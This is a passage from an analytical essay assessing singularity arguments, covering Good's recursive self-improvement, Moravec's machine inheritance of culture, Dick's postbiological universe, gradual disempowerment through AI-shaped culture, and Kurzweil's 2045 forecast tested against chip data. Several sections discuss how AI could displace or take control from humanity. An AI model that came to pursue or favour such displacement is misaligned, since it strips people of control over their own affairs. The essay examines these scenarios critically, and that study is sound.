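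These numbers refute Bostrom's assumption of constant effort, but they damage Good's argument less than they first seem to. The transistor count doubled about 21 times while the effort needed for each doubling rose 18-fold, so each doubling made the next one only about 14% harder. By contrast, corn yields only about doubled while the research needed for a given rate of growth rose 12-fold, even on the broader measure that includes crop protection.

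The difference matters because AI systems may do the research themselves. If a program is improved to need half as much computing, twice as many copies can run on the same machines, whereas better corn does not produce more plant breeders. If AI research resembles chip research, twice as many researchers would more than make up for a task that is 14% harder, but if it resembles corn breeding, the difficulty would grow faster than the number of researchers.

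Thorstad anticipates part of this reply. He accepts that machines may cope better than people with a growing stock of knowledge, but says that the easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking for them. That is true, but it is compatible with the reply. As in Alexander's version of the population loop, the outcome depends on whether the number of researchers grows faster than the problems get harder. Copies that duplicate one another's work would add less than the same number of researchers working on different problems.

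Ord adds that a growing number of copies is an explosion of labour, not intelligence. Economists' models mostly treat AI as becoming cheaper to run, because that is easier to measure than intelligence. He regards these models as roughly a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent, but says the explosion Good described still needs a model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) takes up this distinction, separating the returns to efficiency from the returns to capability, and identifies diminishing returns to research as the obstacle an explosion must overcome.

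Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) dispute that ideas are getting harder to find. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, they object that Bloom and colleagues infer the number of ideas from growth, which assumes that the two always move together. Fort and colleagues instead counted patents, using census records of all US firms with employees. Patents per dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017. When a firm raised its research spending by 1%, its patents rose by 0.26% at the start of the period and by 0.48% near the end. The link between a firm's patents and its growth did not weaken, but the growth that patents do not explain declined.

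Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas. Their result still matters, because if regulation or weak competition slowed the economy, machine researchers might not face the same slowdown. The result does less to undermine the chip figures, which measure transistors per chip rather than sales or output. Good's loop also depends on improvement, not on the number of patents. A machine that had twice as many ideas as its predecessor but got half as much from each would improve no faster.

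### Bottlenecks and physical limits

The slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. If engineers eliminate nine-tenths of a program's running time but cannot reduce the last tenth, the program runs only ten times faster. Thorstad takes this point from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues and applies it to AI. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and he finds it implausible that all of these could suddenly become thousands of times more efficient.

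A tenfold increase would still be dramatic, since it would compress a decade of progress into a year. The bottleneck objection therefore limits how far an explosion could go but does not show that one could never start. The limit is tighter if clever thinking cannot replace experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the sceptical view that it cannot, because researchers must eventually test their ideas in experiments that use a great deal of computing. A better designer might need fewer experiments because it chose them well. But if every new system had to train for three months, for example, each generation would take at least that long, however clever the designer was.

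Thorstad's physical objection also uses chips as evidence. The smallest transistors are only about ten times the width of an atom, packing them more tightly makes them overheat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Chalmers accepts that physics limits intelligence but sees little reason to think that humans are near the limit, because it would be a surprising coincidence if evolution had just reached it.

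Thorstad claims that growth slows while engineers look for ways around each limit. This reply addresses a different claim, that physics rules out superhuman machines. Still, some slowing is compatible with Good's conclusion, which requires machines far more intelligent than people but not an infinite quantity of anything.

### Intelligence is not one quantity

Describing a 10% gain in intelligence assumes that intelligence can be measured on a scale. After hearing Chalmers present the argument, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained in a comment on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers's published article does define them, but by comparison with an average person, the most intelligent person and a mouse, which assumes a single scale for people, mice and machines.

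Whether growth in intelligence counts as an explosion can depend on the scale used to measure it. Thorstad cites research by Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. In each field, the computing power used grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. He concludes that intelligence grows much more slowly than the underlying hardware. The best chips of 2022 had 33 million times as many transistors as those of 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

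But for chess and Go, the straight line comes from the rating system. Players are rated on the Elo scale, on which every 400 points of advantage multiply the odds of winning by ten. A program whose rating rises steadily is therefore improving its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially. Chalmers concedes more generally that if the argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled version of that measure.

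He therefore restates the argument without relying on the concept of intelligence. The new version requires an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, where better programmers create systems that program better still. Improving that ability must also improve others, such as scientific reasoning. This link has to hold only for one type of system that people can build, not for every possible mind. A system that lacked some skill might still be able to design another that had it.

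This version is easier to test but implies less. After an explosion in programming ability, machines would outpace programmers, but to displace people from decisions about their own affairs, they would also need judgement about politics, persuasion and war. Chalmers admits that he does not know how closely such abilities are linked. Some critics go further and attribute human success more to shared culture than to individual intelligence.

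### Measuring the unstated premise

*Humanity in the Age of AI*, published in December 2025, objects that Good's hypothesis had gone sixty years without empirical support and that no system had ever shown sustained, open-ended self-improvement without people. This is a weak refutation because Good was describing what would happen once machines surpassed people at design, so he would not have expected an explosion before then either. Machines have also begun to contribute to design. Ord's examples include AI systems that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices and helped write the code for new AI systems. Still, the lack of a counterexample in sixty years is not evidence for Good's hypothesis.

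Most of his argument needs no experiment. Designing machines is intellectual work, and a machine that is better at all such work is better at design by definition. The proportionality thesis is the empirical premise, and ordinary progress in AI does not test it, because each new system is usually built with more chips, data and staff than the last. To test it properly, researchers would give each generation of AI the same computing budget, data and human help, ask it to build its own successor, and record how much better the successor was and how long the work took.

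*What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of recursive self-improvement, recommends tracking gains together with the time and resources they take, and checking whether the improvement carries over to other fields. It also warns that progress over a few generations does not establish sustained acceleration. Suppose the first gain is 10% and each later one is a twentieth smaller than the one before. The first three gains would be 10%, 9.5% and 9%, which could easily be mistaken for a constant rate if the measurements were noisy. But the machines would never exceed about seven times their starting level.

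## Moravec: culture that no longer needs human carriers

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1987), in *Human Culture*, based his forecast on inheritance, the passing of information from one generation to the next, rather than on intelligence, as Good and Vinge had. He gave the paper at a workshop on artificial life in Los Alamos and developed the idea a year later in his book *Mind Children*. The book contains the most direct statement of the claim that cultural evolution could supersede human history, predicting a "postbiological" future with humanity "swept away by the tide of cultural change".

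### From genes to machines

Moravec's argument begins with genes, which once carried almost everything that living things inherited. In *After Life*, Moravec (1989) describes each human body as the product of a DNA tape holding about a billion bits of information. Evolution found those bits by trial and error over at least three billion years.

Evolution then produced animals that could learn. Moravec calls learning a faster kind of evolution, because an animal can change the connections in its nervous system within its own lifetime. But what it learns dies with it. A person's genes usually survive in children and relatives, but Moravec complains that too much of a person's hard-won mental life is lost.

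Culture removes part of that drawback. People teach one another and write things down, so a growing stock of information passes down the generations outside the genes, in brains, libraries and computers. Printing spread this information faster, and Moravec thinks it also sped up cultural evolution.

Culture still depends on human beings, however, because someone has to read the books in a library, use them and replace them when they fall apart. Moravec observed that machines were doing more of this work each year. He concluded that once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help, culture will pass directly from one generation of machines to the next, and human DNA will be "out of a job". He expected machines as complex as people within a century, or by about 2088, but gave no date for the takeover.

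The first half of the argument has recent support. In the University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*, Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood say that culture is overtaking genetics as the main force in human evolution because it solves problems much faster. For example, people with poor eyesight buy glasses instead of waiting for better eyes to evolve. In Discover magazine, McCall quotes their speculation that genes will eventually become secondary blueprints that culture governs. But people still carry culture in this account, so the theory doesn't imply that machines will take over culture.

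Software can copy itself in seconds, but to reproduce without people, a machine culture would also have to run its own mines, chip factories and power stations. If machines did all the research but people still repaired the power lines, the culture would still depend on people, and they could stop it.

Even if machines became completely independent of people, that would not by itself sweep humanity away. Moravec concludes that it would by describing the change as an evolutionary race that DNA loses, which assumes that machines and people compete for the same resources and that nobody protects the loser. Cars made horses unnecessary for most transport, yet horses still exist, although people decide how many. In the same way, humans would be displaced but would still exist. To show that they would be replaced, Moravec would also need a reason to think that independent machines would leave no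 room for them.

### The takeover that Cairns-Smith proposed

Moravec took the idea of a genetic takeover from Graham Cairns-Smith, a University of Glasgow chemist who published a book with that title in 1982. *Mind Children* devotes two early pages to Cairns-Smith's theories, according to *A. G. Cairns-Smith*, a page on references to his work. Cairns-Smith was trying to explain how life could have begun when its genetic system is so complicated. According to *Clays and the Origin of Life*, he proposed that this system evolved later, inside organisms that already used a simpler one that was much more likely to assemble by itself.

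His candidate for the simpler system was clay. A clay crystal grows in layers, and a pattern of irregularities in one layer might reappear in the next. Patterns that helped a crystal survive or spread would become more common. Some might help by aiding the formation of organic molecules, such as those in a protective coating. At first these molecules helped the clay survive or spread, but in time they became able to copy themselves without it.

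In Moravec's analogy, people correspond to the clay. They build machines because machines are useful to them, and the machines gradually take on more of the work of preserving and extending culture. In a talk on the idea, Tyler compares the present arrangement to a horse and cart, half organic and half machine. He adds that a later technology need not descend from the one it displaces, as with typewriters, which owe little to the design of pens.

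The clay theory is a shaky precedent because it is still uncertain whether clay can pass on its patterns in this way. Biologists have more confidence in a different takeover, in which DNA replaced the related molecule RNA as the carrier of genes. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2015) simulated this takeover in *The emergence of DNA in the RNA world*. In their computer model, DNA could start to take over once an RNA molecule appeared that helped make DNA's building blocks. But the change was unstable and could not spread through the population unless the researchers altered some of the settings. A new carrier of information may therefore begin to work and still fail to establish itself. RNA also remains essential in every living cell, so an old carrier can lose its main role without disappearing.

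The analogy is weakest on choice, because people can foresee what machines will do and can stop making them, whereas clay could do neither with organic molecules. Moravec himself said that people had acquired "partial sight" and could guide evolution. He wanted them to use that ability to create the machines, and thought they could take pride in such descendants.

### Dick's postbiological universe

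In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, the historian of science Steven Dick (2003) extended Moravec's forecast to any civilisation in the universe. The oldest Sun-like stars formed about 12.5 billion years ago, and intelligence took roughly five billion years to evolve on Earth, so Dick calculated that the first intelligent beings could have appeared 7.5 billion years ago. If their civilisations survived, they have had ample time to build machines that outlasted them. He therefore suggested that we may live in a postbiological universe, where most intelligence is artificial.

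Dick supports this with the principle that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved", which he calls the Intelligence Principle. He argues that knowledge gives a society a competitive advantage, so one that declines to increase its intelligence puts itself at risk. He expects a civilisation to become a mixture of biology and machinery within 1,000 years of inventing computers, and to be almost certainly postbiological after that.

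Dick estimates that only one civilisation in a million is biological, by comparing a biological phase of 1,000 years with a history of a billion years. The estimate depends heavily on how long civilisations last. If they typically lasted a million years, one in a thousand would be biological at any given time, and if they lasted 2,000 years, half would be. Humanity, the only known example, has used radio for about a century, and he admits that we know almost nothing about the typical lifetime.

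He also acknowledges that there is no accepted theory of cultural evolution and that he is extrapolating from trends on Earth. He considers that moral objections might slow the development of AI, but thinks they may lose their force over the long term. That conclusion is premature, because an advantage in competition does not guarantee that people will pursue it. Natural selection favours those who leave more descendants, yet parents with food to spare chose to have fewer children, and population growth slowed.

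Dick also quotes an older warning by Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway, who wrote in 1966 that any society that developed highly intelligent automata must resign itself to their control. The only protection they could see was to keep the machines much less intelligent than their makers and to destroy them or clear their memories at regular intervals. Moravec's takeover requires each generation of machines to build on what the last had learned, and clearing their memories would prevent that.

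### Is culture really faster than biology?

Moravec and Dick both assume that culture changes much faster than living things do. Perreault's comparison of artefacts with animal bodies supports them, with qualifications. He measured change in darwins, a unit named after the naturalist:

rate = |ln x₂ − ln x₁| / Δt

Here x₁ and x₂ are the average sizes of something at the start and end of an interval of Δt million years. If the walls of a type of pot thicken from 10 to 11 millimetres in a century, the rate is about 950 darwins.

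Biological rates of change fall more steeply than cultural ones as the measurement interval gets longer. On Perreault's fitted lines, artefacts and animals both change by roughly 1% over about a month, and each tenfold increase in the interval multiplies the ratio of cultural to biological change by about 1.6. Culture's advantage is therefore small from one year to the next and comes mostly from change that accumulates over centuries.

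Animals that breed every year also go through 20 generations in the time people take to go through one. When Perreault measured change per generation, culture changed faster over every interval. His figures may still understate the fastest cultural change, because archaeologists often cannot tell whether a community changed its pottery quickly or a different community moved in.

In 2020 Ben Lambert, Armand Leroi and their colleagues published a study that seemed to contradict this. They compared modern culture with some of the best-known examples of animal evolution, including Darwin's finches and the scarlet tiger moth. Scientific American's *Pop Culture's Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution* gives the size of each cultural sample:

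| Sample | Period | Number | Traits, for example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songs in the US Billboard Hot 100 | 1960–2010 | 17,094 | Loud guitar, smooth harmonies |
| Car models sold in the US | 1950–2010 | 2,210 | Engine power, wheelbase |
| American, Irish and English novels | 1840–1890 | 2,203 | Topics such as grief and aristocracy |
| Articles in the British Medical Journal | 1960–2008 | 170,577 | Medical subjects |

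The researchers tracked how common or how large each trait was over time, much as biologists measure the beaks of finches. They found that modern culture changes about as fast as many of the animals they compared it with. But biologists had studied these animals in the hope of seeing evolution happen, so the researchers were comparing culture with some of the fastest evolution in the wild.

Perreault objected in Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020) that most of those animals breed about once a year. He thought the relevant comparison was with a species whose generations are as long as ours. Leroi replied that a song's "offspring" are the songs it inspires, which take about a year to write and release, so animals that breed yearly are a fair match. But he agreed that even the slowest cultural objects in the study evolve faster than human biology.

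The two studies also differ in the animals they cover. Perreault left out populations whose surroundings people had disturbed. Lambert and his colleagues included the peppered moths of northern England, whose colour changed quickly as industrial soot increased and later declined.

The results support the claim that culture changes faster than human bodies, but not the broader claim that it changes far faster than living things in general, since finches can evolve as fast as pop music. Moravec needs only the narrower claim to explain why genes have become less important. But a takeover by machines also depends on how fast machines evolve, and Lambert's team had no data on computers or mobile phones. Leroi said that computers would almost certainly turn out to evolve very fast compared with living things.

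The reason for the slow change matters more to Moravec's thesis than the speed itself. According to Cosmos' *Modern culture isn't evolving that quickly*, the researchers attributed the slow change to "some constraining force". Leroi thinks the force is our love of the familiar. Listeners tire of guitar rock, then welcome it back when it sounds fresh again, so the charts vary a lot from year to year but much less over fifty years. If he is right, human taste slows culture down, and machines that produced culture for other machines might not have this constraint.

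### When selection no longer passes through people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over culture without any machine trying to seize power. Until now, every idea has needed human hosts. A sect that forbade its members to eat would die out, and a custom that made a community too weak to work would spread poorly. This dependence has kept culture broadly compatible with human survival, although nobody designed it to. *Memetic Capture* (2026) calls the constraint "weak but real". War and tobacco use, for example, have persisted despite killing many people.

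If AI systems write, choose and pass on much of the culture, an idea can spread because it suits those systems or the companies that run them, even if it harms people. AI could also make culture evolve faster, leaving people less time to recognise a harmful idea before the next one arrives.

The printing press and recommendation algorithms also changed which ideas spread, but people still produced the ideas. *Memetic Capture* argues that AI could in principle take over every step, including producing ideas. It defines capture as a state in which culture no longer mainly serves people or responds to their preferences, and people cannot recognise what has happened. The last condition makes capture hard to detect from the inside, because if people could correctly report it, their situation would not count as capture.

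Reliance on AI could also weaken the people who are supposed to control it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a population in which some people keep skills that do not depend on AI. In a normal generation, this independence reduces their number of offspring by a fraction c. When AI fails, only they reproduce. If AI fails at random in a proportion p of generations, and p is smaller than c, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run keeps a share p/c of its members independent.

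If staying independent of AI reduces the number of offspring by 10% and AI fails in one generation out of 20, half the lineage stays independent. If AI fails in one generation out of 1,000, only 1% does. That 1% may be enough to survive a failure but too few to restrain AI at other times. More reliable AI therefore leaves fewer people able to control it, although nobody has decided to give up control. But the model leaves out deliberate precautions. Airlines make pilots practise flying by hand even though autopilots rarely fail, and governments could require something similar.

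*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to Kulveit and colleagues, accepts that culture will lose an old constraint when it no longer needs productive workers. But it argues that people will still decide which culture sells, because they will own most of the wealth. It also argues that people who consume harmful material will visibly do badly, and that others will copy those who do well.

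A commenter, apparently Kulveit, replies that this treats preferences as fixed when culture largely creates them, so whoever produces most of the culture can shape what consumers want. The commenter points out that people who earn a little money from anonymous posts already influence billionaires. The critic answers that people will own the AI systems that make the culture and so will still control what shapes their preferences.

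A company can own a system and still let it produce whatever keeps users watching, because a competitor would otherwise take those users. But that does not show that harmful culture would win. Another commenter suggests that if machine-made material is cheap, groups that favour human interests could make theirs equally engaging with 1% of the total budget, in which case audiences might prefer it.

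The two sides also disagree about whether formal power lasts. The apparent reply from Kulveit compares future owners and politicians to the British monarch, in whose name officials collect taxes that the monarch no longer controls. A commenter objects that kings did not lose their power gradually and unnoticed, since Charles I and Louis XVI were executed and later kings gave way partly because they knew this. This is a good objection to the example, but it does not show that power can never be lost unnoticed.

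The critic also argues that a gradual process gives people time to understand it and respond. This is an advantage over a sudden takeover only while people can still act. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only when people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. By that standard, letting an AI system choose the news or draft a law is delegation as long as people can change the rules. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) similarly says that deferring to AI is not harmful in itself, but becomes disempowering when it distorts people's view of reality or leads them to judgements or actions that do not reflect their values.

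*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI will progress without interruption. The mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe requires AI to take over much of the production and selection of culture, so a long halt in progress might leave the old constraint partly in place. Their argument coherently explains how people could be displaced, and it fills a gap in Moravec's, which never explained how people would lose control of a culture they had made. It still lacks measurements showing that harmful ideas spread more easily once machines pass them on.

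### If culture is the secret of human success

The philosopher Neil Levy (2016), in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, argues that cumulative culture made our species dominant, and that intelligence achieves much less without it. He thinks fears of superintelligent machines rest on the common mistake of attributing our dominance to intelligence.

He supports this with the fates of explorers. In 1846 two British ships became stuck in the ice at King William Island in the Arctic. The crews were well equipped and their commander, John Franklin, was on his fourth Arctic expedition, but all of them died. About fifty years later the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island and survived because the Netsilik Inuit taught him how. In Australia in 1861, members of the Burke and Wills expedition copied how Aboriginal people ground the seeds of the nardoo plant but did not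 know to roast them first, so the food filled their stomachs but deprived them of vitamin B.

Levy also describes an experiment in which chimpanzees and children watched someone use a rake, tines down, to pull in sweets. The chimpanzees turned the rake over, which worked better, while the children tended to copy what they had seen. The chimpanzees behaved more intelligently in this test, but Levy thinks a habit of faithful copying has served people better, since nobody could work out alone everything needed to live in the Arctic.

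It follows that a machine could be more intelligent than any person and still be unable to dominate people. This is a serious problem for Good, whose argument relies on intelligence alone. It is a much smaller problem for Moravec, who also thought that culture was what mattered and expected machines to inherit it.

Levy himself replies that if machines can be intelligent, he sees no reason why they cannot have culture, and that they could start with the contents of our digitised books and journals. This reply is stronger now than it was in 2016, because developers train language models on enormous quantities of human writing. But as Levy notes, writing may not capture some practical skills. A system that has absorbed a culture also does not necessarily add to it, though experiments on populations of AI systems can test whether they do.

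He still expects machines and people to be partners. People are poor at finding faults in their own theories but good at finding them in other people's, so groups reason better when their members disagree. Machines would therefore benefit from minds unlike their own, so they would have a reason to keep people flourishing. The machines' innovations would also become available to people, as inventions have often spread between rival groups.

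Levy concedes that machines might simulate the diversity they need, or advance too quickly for people to benefit. Another problem is that a machine society seeking different opinions might need only a few thousand human advisers, and it could consult them without letting them decide anything. The partnership argument gives some reason to doubt that machines would replace people entirely, but little reason to think people would avoid displacement.

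### Whether it would still be history

Moravec called the machines our descendants, and Dick suggested that "humanity" could include artificial offspring. By that definition, humanity would continue after the last human had died, which makes the forecast sound gentler but doesn't change what it predicts for people.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari distinguishes more clearly between human history, the part of history that people dominate, and history as a whole. He has warned that AI could end human history while history itself continued, which corresponds to displacement rather than replacement.

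The philosopher of history Zoltán Boldizsár Simon doubts that such a change would fit our idea of history. He argues that modern historical thinking connects past and future as stages in the development of a single subject, such as humanity or a nation. Forecasts of a singularity describe the arrival of a new subject, so that arrival cannot be understood as the next stage in humanity's development.

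Moravec's version fits this description only in part, because he expected culture to continue when its carriers changed from humans to machines. A historian could trace arithmetic without a break from Babylonian tablets through school textbooks to the work of machines, but the history of marriage or of parliaments might end with the takeover.

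## Kurzweil: the law of accelerating returns and the 2045 date

Ray Kurzweil's companies developed speech recognition software, music synthesisers and a reading machine for blind people. He expects people and machines to merge and carry culture on together, whereas Moravec expected machines to carry it on without people. Kurzweil forecasts that computers will match human intelligence by 2029 and that the singularity will come in 2045. He bases both dates largely on price-performance, the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys.

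### The law and the six epochs

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argues that every evolutionary process, biological or technological, accelerates because each stage produces methods that the next stage uses. For example, engineers design new chips on computers that run on the previous ones. People also invest more in improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Any given method eventually reaches its limit, but Kurzweil holds that a new one then takes over.

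Kurzweil estimates that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. At that rate from 2000 onwards, the twenty-first century would contain about 14,800 years of progress at the pace of 2000. He gives a figure of about 20,000 because he thinks the acceleration is speeding up. Progress is much harder to measure than computing speed, however, and nobody can measure a "year" of it. His evidence for the doubling is largely a chart of milestones since the origin of life, and the trend it shows depends on which milestones one picks.

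Forecasts that assume a constant rate of progress can be badly wrong. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, recalls that in 1990 many biochemists doubted that anyone could transcribe the human genome in fifteen years, because they had just spent a year on one ten-thousandth of it. At that pace the job would have taken 10,000 years. If output doubled every year, it would take 14 years, and the project met its target.

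The same book divides the history of the universe into six epochs, according to where information is stored. The first four store it in atoms and molecules, DNA, brains and technology, respectively. In the fifth, which begins with the singularity, human intelligence merges with technology. In the sixth, intelligence spreads through the universe and reorganises matter so that it can compute. The first three epochs are close to Moravec's account of genes and learning. The last two are forecasts, and numbering them in one sequence with past epochs makes them look better established than they are.

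Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, explains that his singularity metaphor refers to the event horizon around a black hole, beyond which an outside observer can hardly see. He expects growth to become too fast for people without enhanced brains to follow, but he does not expect its speed, or anything else, to become infinite.

### Finite or infinite growth

The appendix to the 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), turns the law into equations. V is the speed of computation that a unit of money buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that speed is proportional to knowledge, and that faster computers add to knowledge in proportion to their speed:

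V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V, which together give dW/dt = c₁c₂W

The increase in W is proportional to W, so growth is exponential. To include the second feedback, he adds the resources N that people devote to computing, and assumes that these grow exponentially too:

N = c₃e^(c₄t) and dW/dt = c₂NV, with the solution W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)]

The solution has one exponential inside another, so the growth is double-exponential and W stays finite.

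Kurzweil then considers dW/dt = W^a, which reaches infinity at a finite date for any a above 1. He rejects this because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and because the trends so far fit a double exponential. The first reason is open to Sandberg's objection that a model can fit for a long time and then fail. Finite matter and energy would also eventually stop double-exponential growth.

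A more serious problem is that Kurzweil's equations leave out part of the feedback he describes, which is why growth in his model stays finite. He says that people invest more in computing because computing has improved, which means that resources, N, depend on W. But in his equations N depends only on time, and would grow at the same rate if computers stopped improving. If N rose in proportion to W instead, the increase in knowledge would be proportional to W × W, so a would be 2 and the model would reach infinity. Even a much weaker link between N and W would have the same effect.

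Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, had already encountered this problem. He first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computing speed, so that V = e^W, where V is computing speed, W is knowledge, and the units are chosen to remove the constants. If people work at a steady pace without help from computers, W grows steadily and V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do the work, W grows at the rate V, and V becomes infinite in a finite time.

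Moravec thought this assumption too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. He weakened it step by step and was surprised by how long the infinity remained. He compared two cases in which people and computers work together, so that dW/dt = 1 + V. In the first, speed is proportional to knowledge. In the second, the number of computers also grows in proportion to knowledge, so total computing power grows as the square of knowledge.

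| Time t | V = W, so W = e^t − 1 | V = W², so W = tan t |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 1.72 | 1.56 |
| 1.5 | 3.48 | 14.1 |
| 1.57 | 3.81 | 1,256 |

The exponential in the second column never reaches infinity, while the third column does at t = π/2 (about 1.571). Up to t = 1 the exponential is slightly ahead, so somebody who measured knowledge only that far would see no sign of the third column's later rise to infinity.

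Kurzweil's appendix covers some of the cases between V = W and V = W² that Moravec could not solve. If V is W multiplied by any positive power of W, however small, growth reaches infinity. If V is W multiplied by the logarithm of W, growth is double-exponential and stays finite. Kurzweil prefers the logarithm because of how he values networks. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had suggested that a network of n users is worth n², since each user can reach all the others. Kurzweil replies that when the internet doubles in size, its value to him rises but does not double, so he puts the network's total value at n log n.

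That is plausible for a network, but it is a guess about how knowledge produces more knowledge. Neither he nor Moravec had measured the exponent that determines whether growth stays exponential or reaches infinity. Later figures on chip research, which show each doubling taking more effort than the last, are closer to such a measurement than either set of equations.

### Where 2045 comes from

Kurzweil estimates that a computer needs 10¹⁶ calculations per second to reproduce what all the regions of a human brain do, and that simulating every neuron and connection in detail would take about 10¹⁹. He uses the lower figure and rounds the world's population up to ten billion, which gives 10²⁶ calculations per second for the human race.

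AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs how Kurzweil gets from there to 2045. He expects that in the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world will spend at least a trillion dollars a year on computing. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so each year's new computers will be able to do at least 10²⁶ calculations per second, as many as all human brains together. He does not call this the singularity, because he thinks the change will not be profound enough. By the mid-2040s, he predicts, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and a year's new computers will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains, a change he considers profound enough to call the singularity.

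AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts of AI, objects that Kurzweil never explains why a billion is the right number. If machines equal to all of humanity arrive every year in the early 2030s, they might well transform the world then. The date depends heavily on the threshold. At a trillion dollars a year, the price-performance formula in Kurzweil's appendix gives a millionfold advantage in about 2042, a billionfold one in 2049 and a trillionfold one in 2055. The appendix also gives 2049 as the year when $1,000 buys the capacity of the human race, so 2045 is approximate even within the book.

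Kurzweil has also changed the threshold while keeping the date. In WNYC Studios' *The Future Brain*, he says that the intelligence of the combined human and machine civilisation will have grown a billionfold by 2045, which is why he calls the change a singularity. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, the 2024 sequel, he expects people to extend their minds "many millions-fold" by 2045. The two quantities are not quite the same, but if the date stays fixed when the threshold changes this much, it does not depend very closely on the calculation behind it.

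AI Impacts points out smaller gaps in Kurzweil's argument. He compares the computers produced in one year with all living brains, when he should count all the computers in use. This matters little if computers last only a few years. More importantly, he argues that software will improve quickly but doesn't show that it will be ready when the hardware is.

### What $1,000 buys

The appendix sums up a century of data in one formula for S, the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

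S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 2026, which is 1.26 centuries after 1900, the exponent is 6 × 3.4^1.26 − 11 = 17.04, so S is about 10¹⁷. The table shows how the formula's doubling time shrinks.

| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 14 months |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
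| 2026 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 11 months |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 8 months |

Kurzweil therefore expected $1,000 to buy the capacity of one human brain in about 2023, and ten times as much three years later.

Real chips have improved much more slowly. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, calculates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more computing speed each year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%. At that rate, computing speed per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. By the end of 2025, a dollar bought about 1.4 × 10¹² "bit-operations" per second, which is the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Dividing by eight gives the speed for 8-bit numbers, which are imprecise but good enough for much AI work. $1,000 therefore bought about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ 8-bit calculations per second, or half as many with the more precise 16-bit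 numbers.

The formula gives about 600 times the 8-bit figure and 1,250 times the 16-bit one. Chips in late 2025 had reached the level it gives for 2016 or 2017. Inflation explains a little of the gap if Kurzweil meant 2005 dollars, but Epoch AI's method makes the gap look smaller, because it uses the chips' theoretical top speed and leaves out the cost of the servers around them. Google's TPU v6e offers about two and a half times the average performance per dollar, but Epoch AI prices it at what Google pays its manufacturers, and it still falls short of the formula by a factor of more than 200.

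Kurzweil's own figures show a shortfall too. In the 2024 book he reports that a dollar buys 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, after inflation, and that price-performance doubles about every sixteen months. The formula required a gain of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023. Double-exponential growth also requires the doubling time to shrink, but it has lengthened from the figure of about a year that he gave in 2005. He describes the trend on his new chart, which covers 1939 to 2023 on a logarithmic scale, as a roughly straight line. A straight line on that scale is ordinary exponential growth. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), a twenty-year review of the forecast, finds that his best machine of 2023 was a hundred times too slow for its price to meet the forecast, and notes that the 2024 book avoids new numerical predictions of this kind.

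An earlier Epoch AI study of 470 graphics processors, the chips that have run most AI, found a still longer doubling time for 32-bit calculations, about two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. Kurzweil's sixteen months is shorter partly because he takes the best machine of any type in each period, so his trend includes the gains from switching to a new kind of chip.

If growth continued at 49% a year, $1,000 would buy enough 8-bit computing power to match one human brain in about 2036 and the whole human race in about 2094. Using the growth rates at either end of Epoch AI's range, the second date would be 2079 or 2114. Three years of data are too few for a forecast that far ahead, but these estimates show how much the 2045 date depends on an acceleration that has not appeared.

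The other half of Kurzweil's argument, that cheaper computing attracts more money, has held up better. According to Epoch AI's figures, spending on AI chips rose from about $39 billion in 2023 to $196 billion in 2025. The chips sold in 2025 could perform about 3 × 10²² 8-bit calculations per second, equal to three million brains by Kurzweil's estimate. Sales measured in computing power grew tenfold in the two years to the end of 2025. Spending can't keep growing fivefold every two years for long, because at that rate it would exceed the size of the present world economy in about seven years.

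### When one technology runs out

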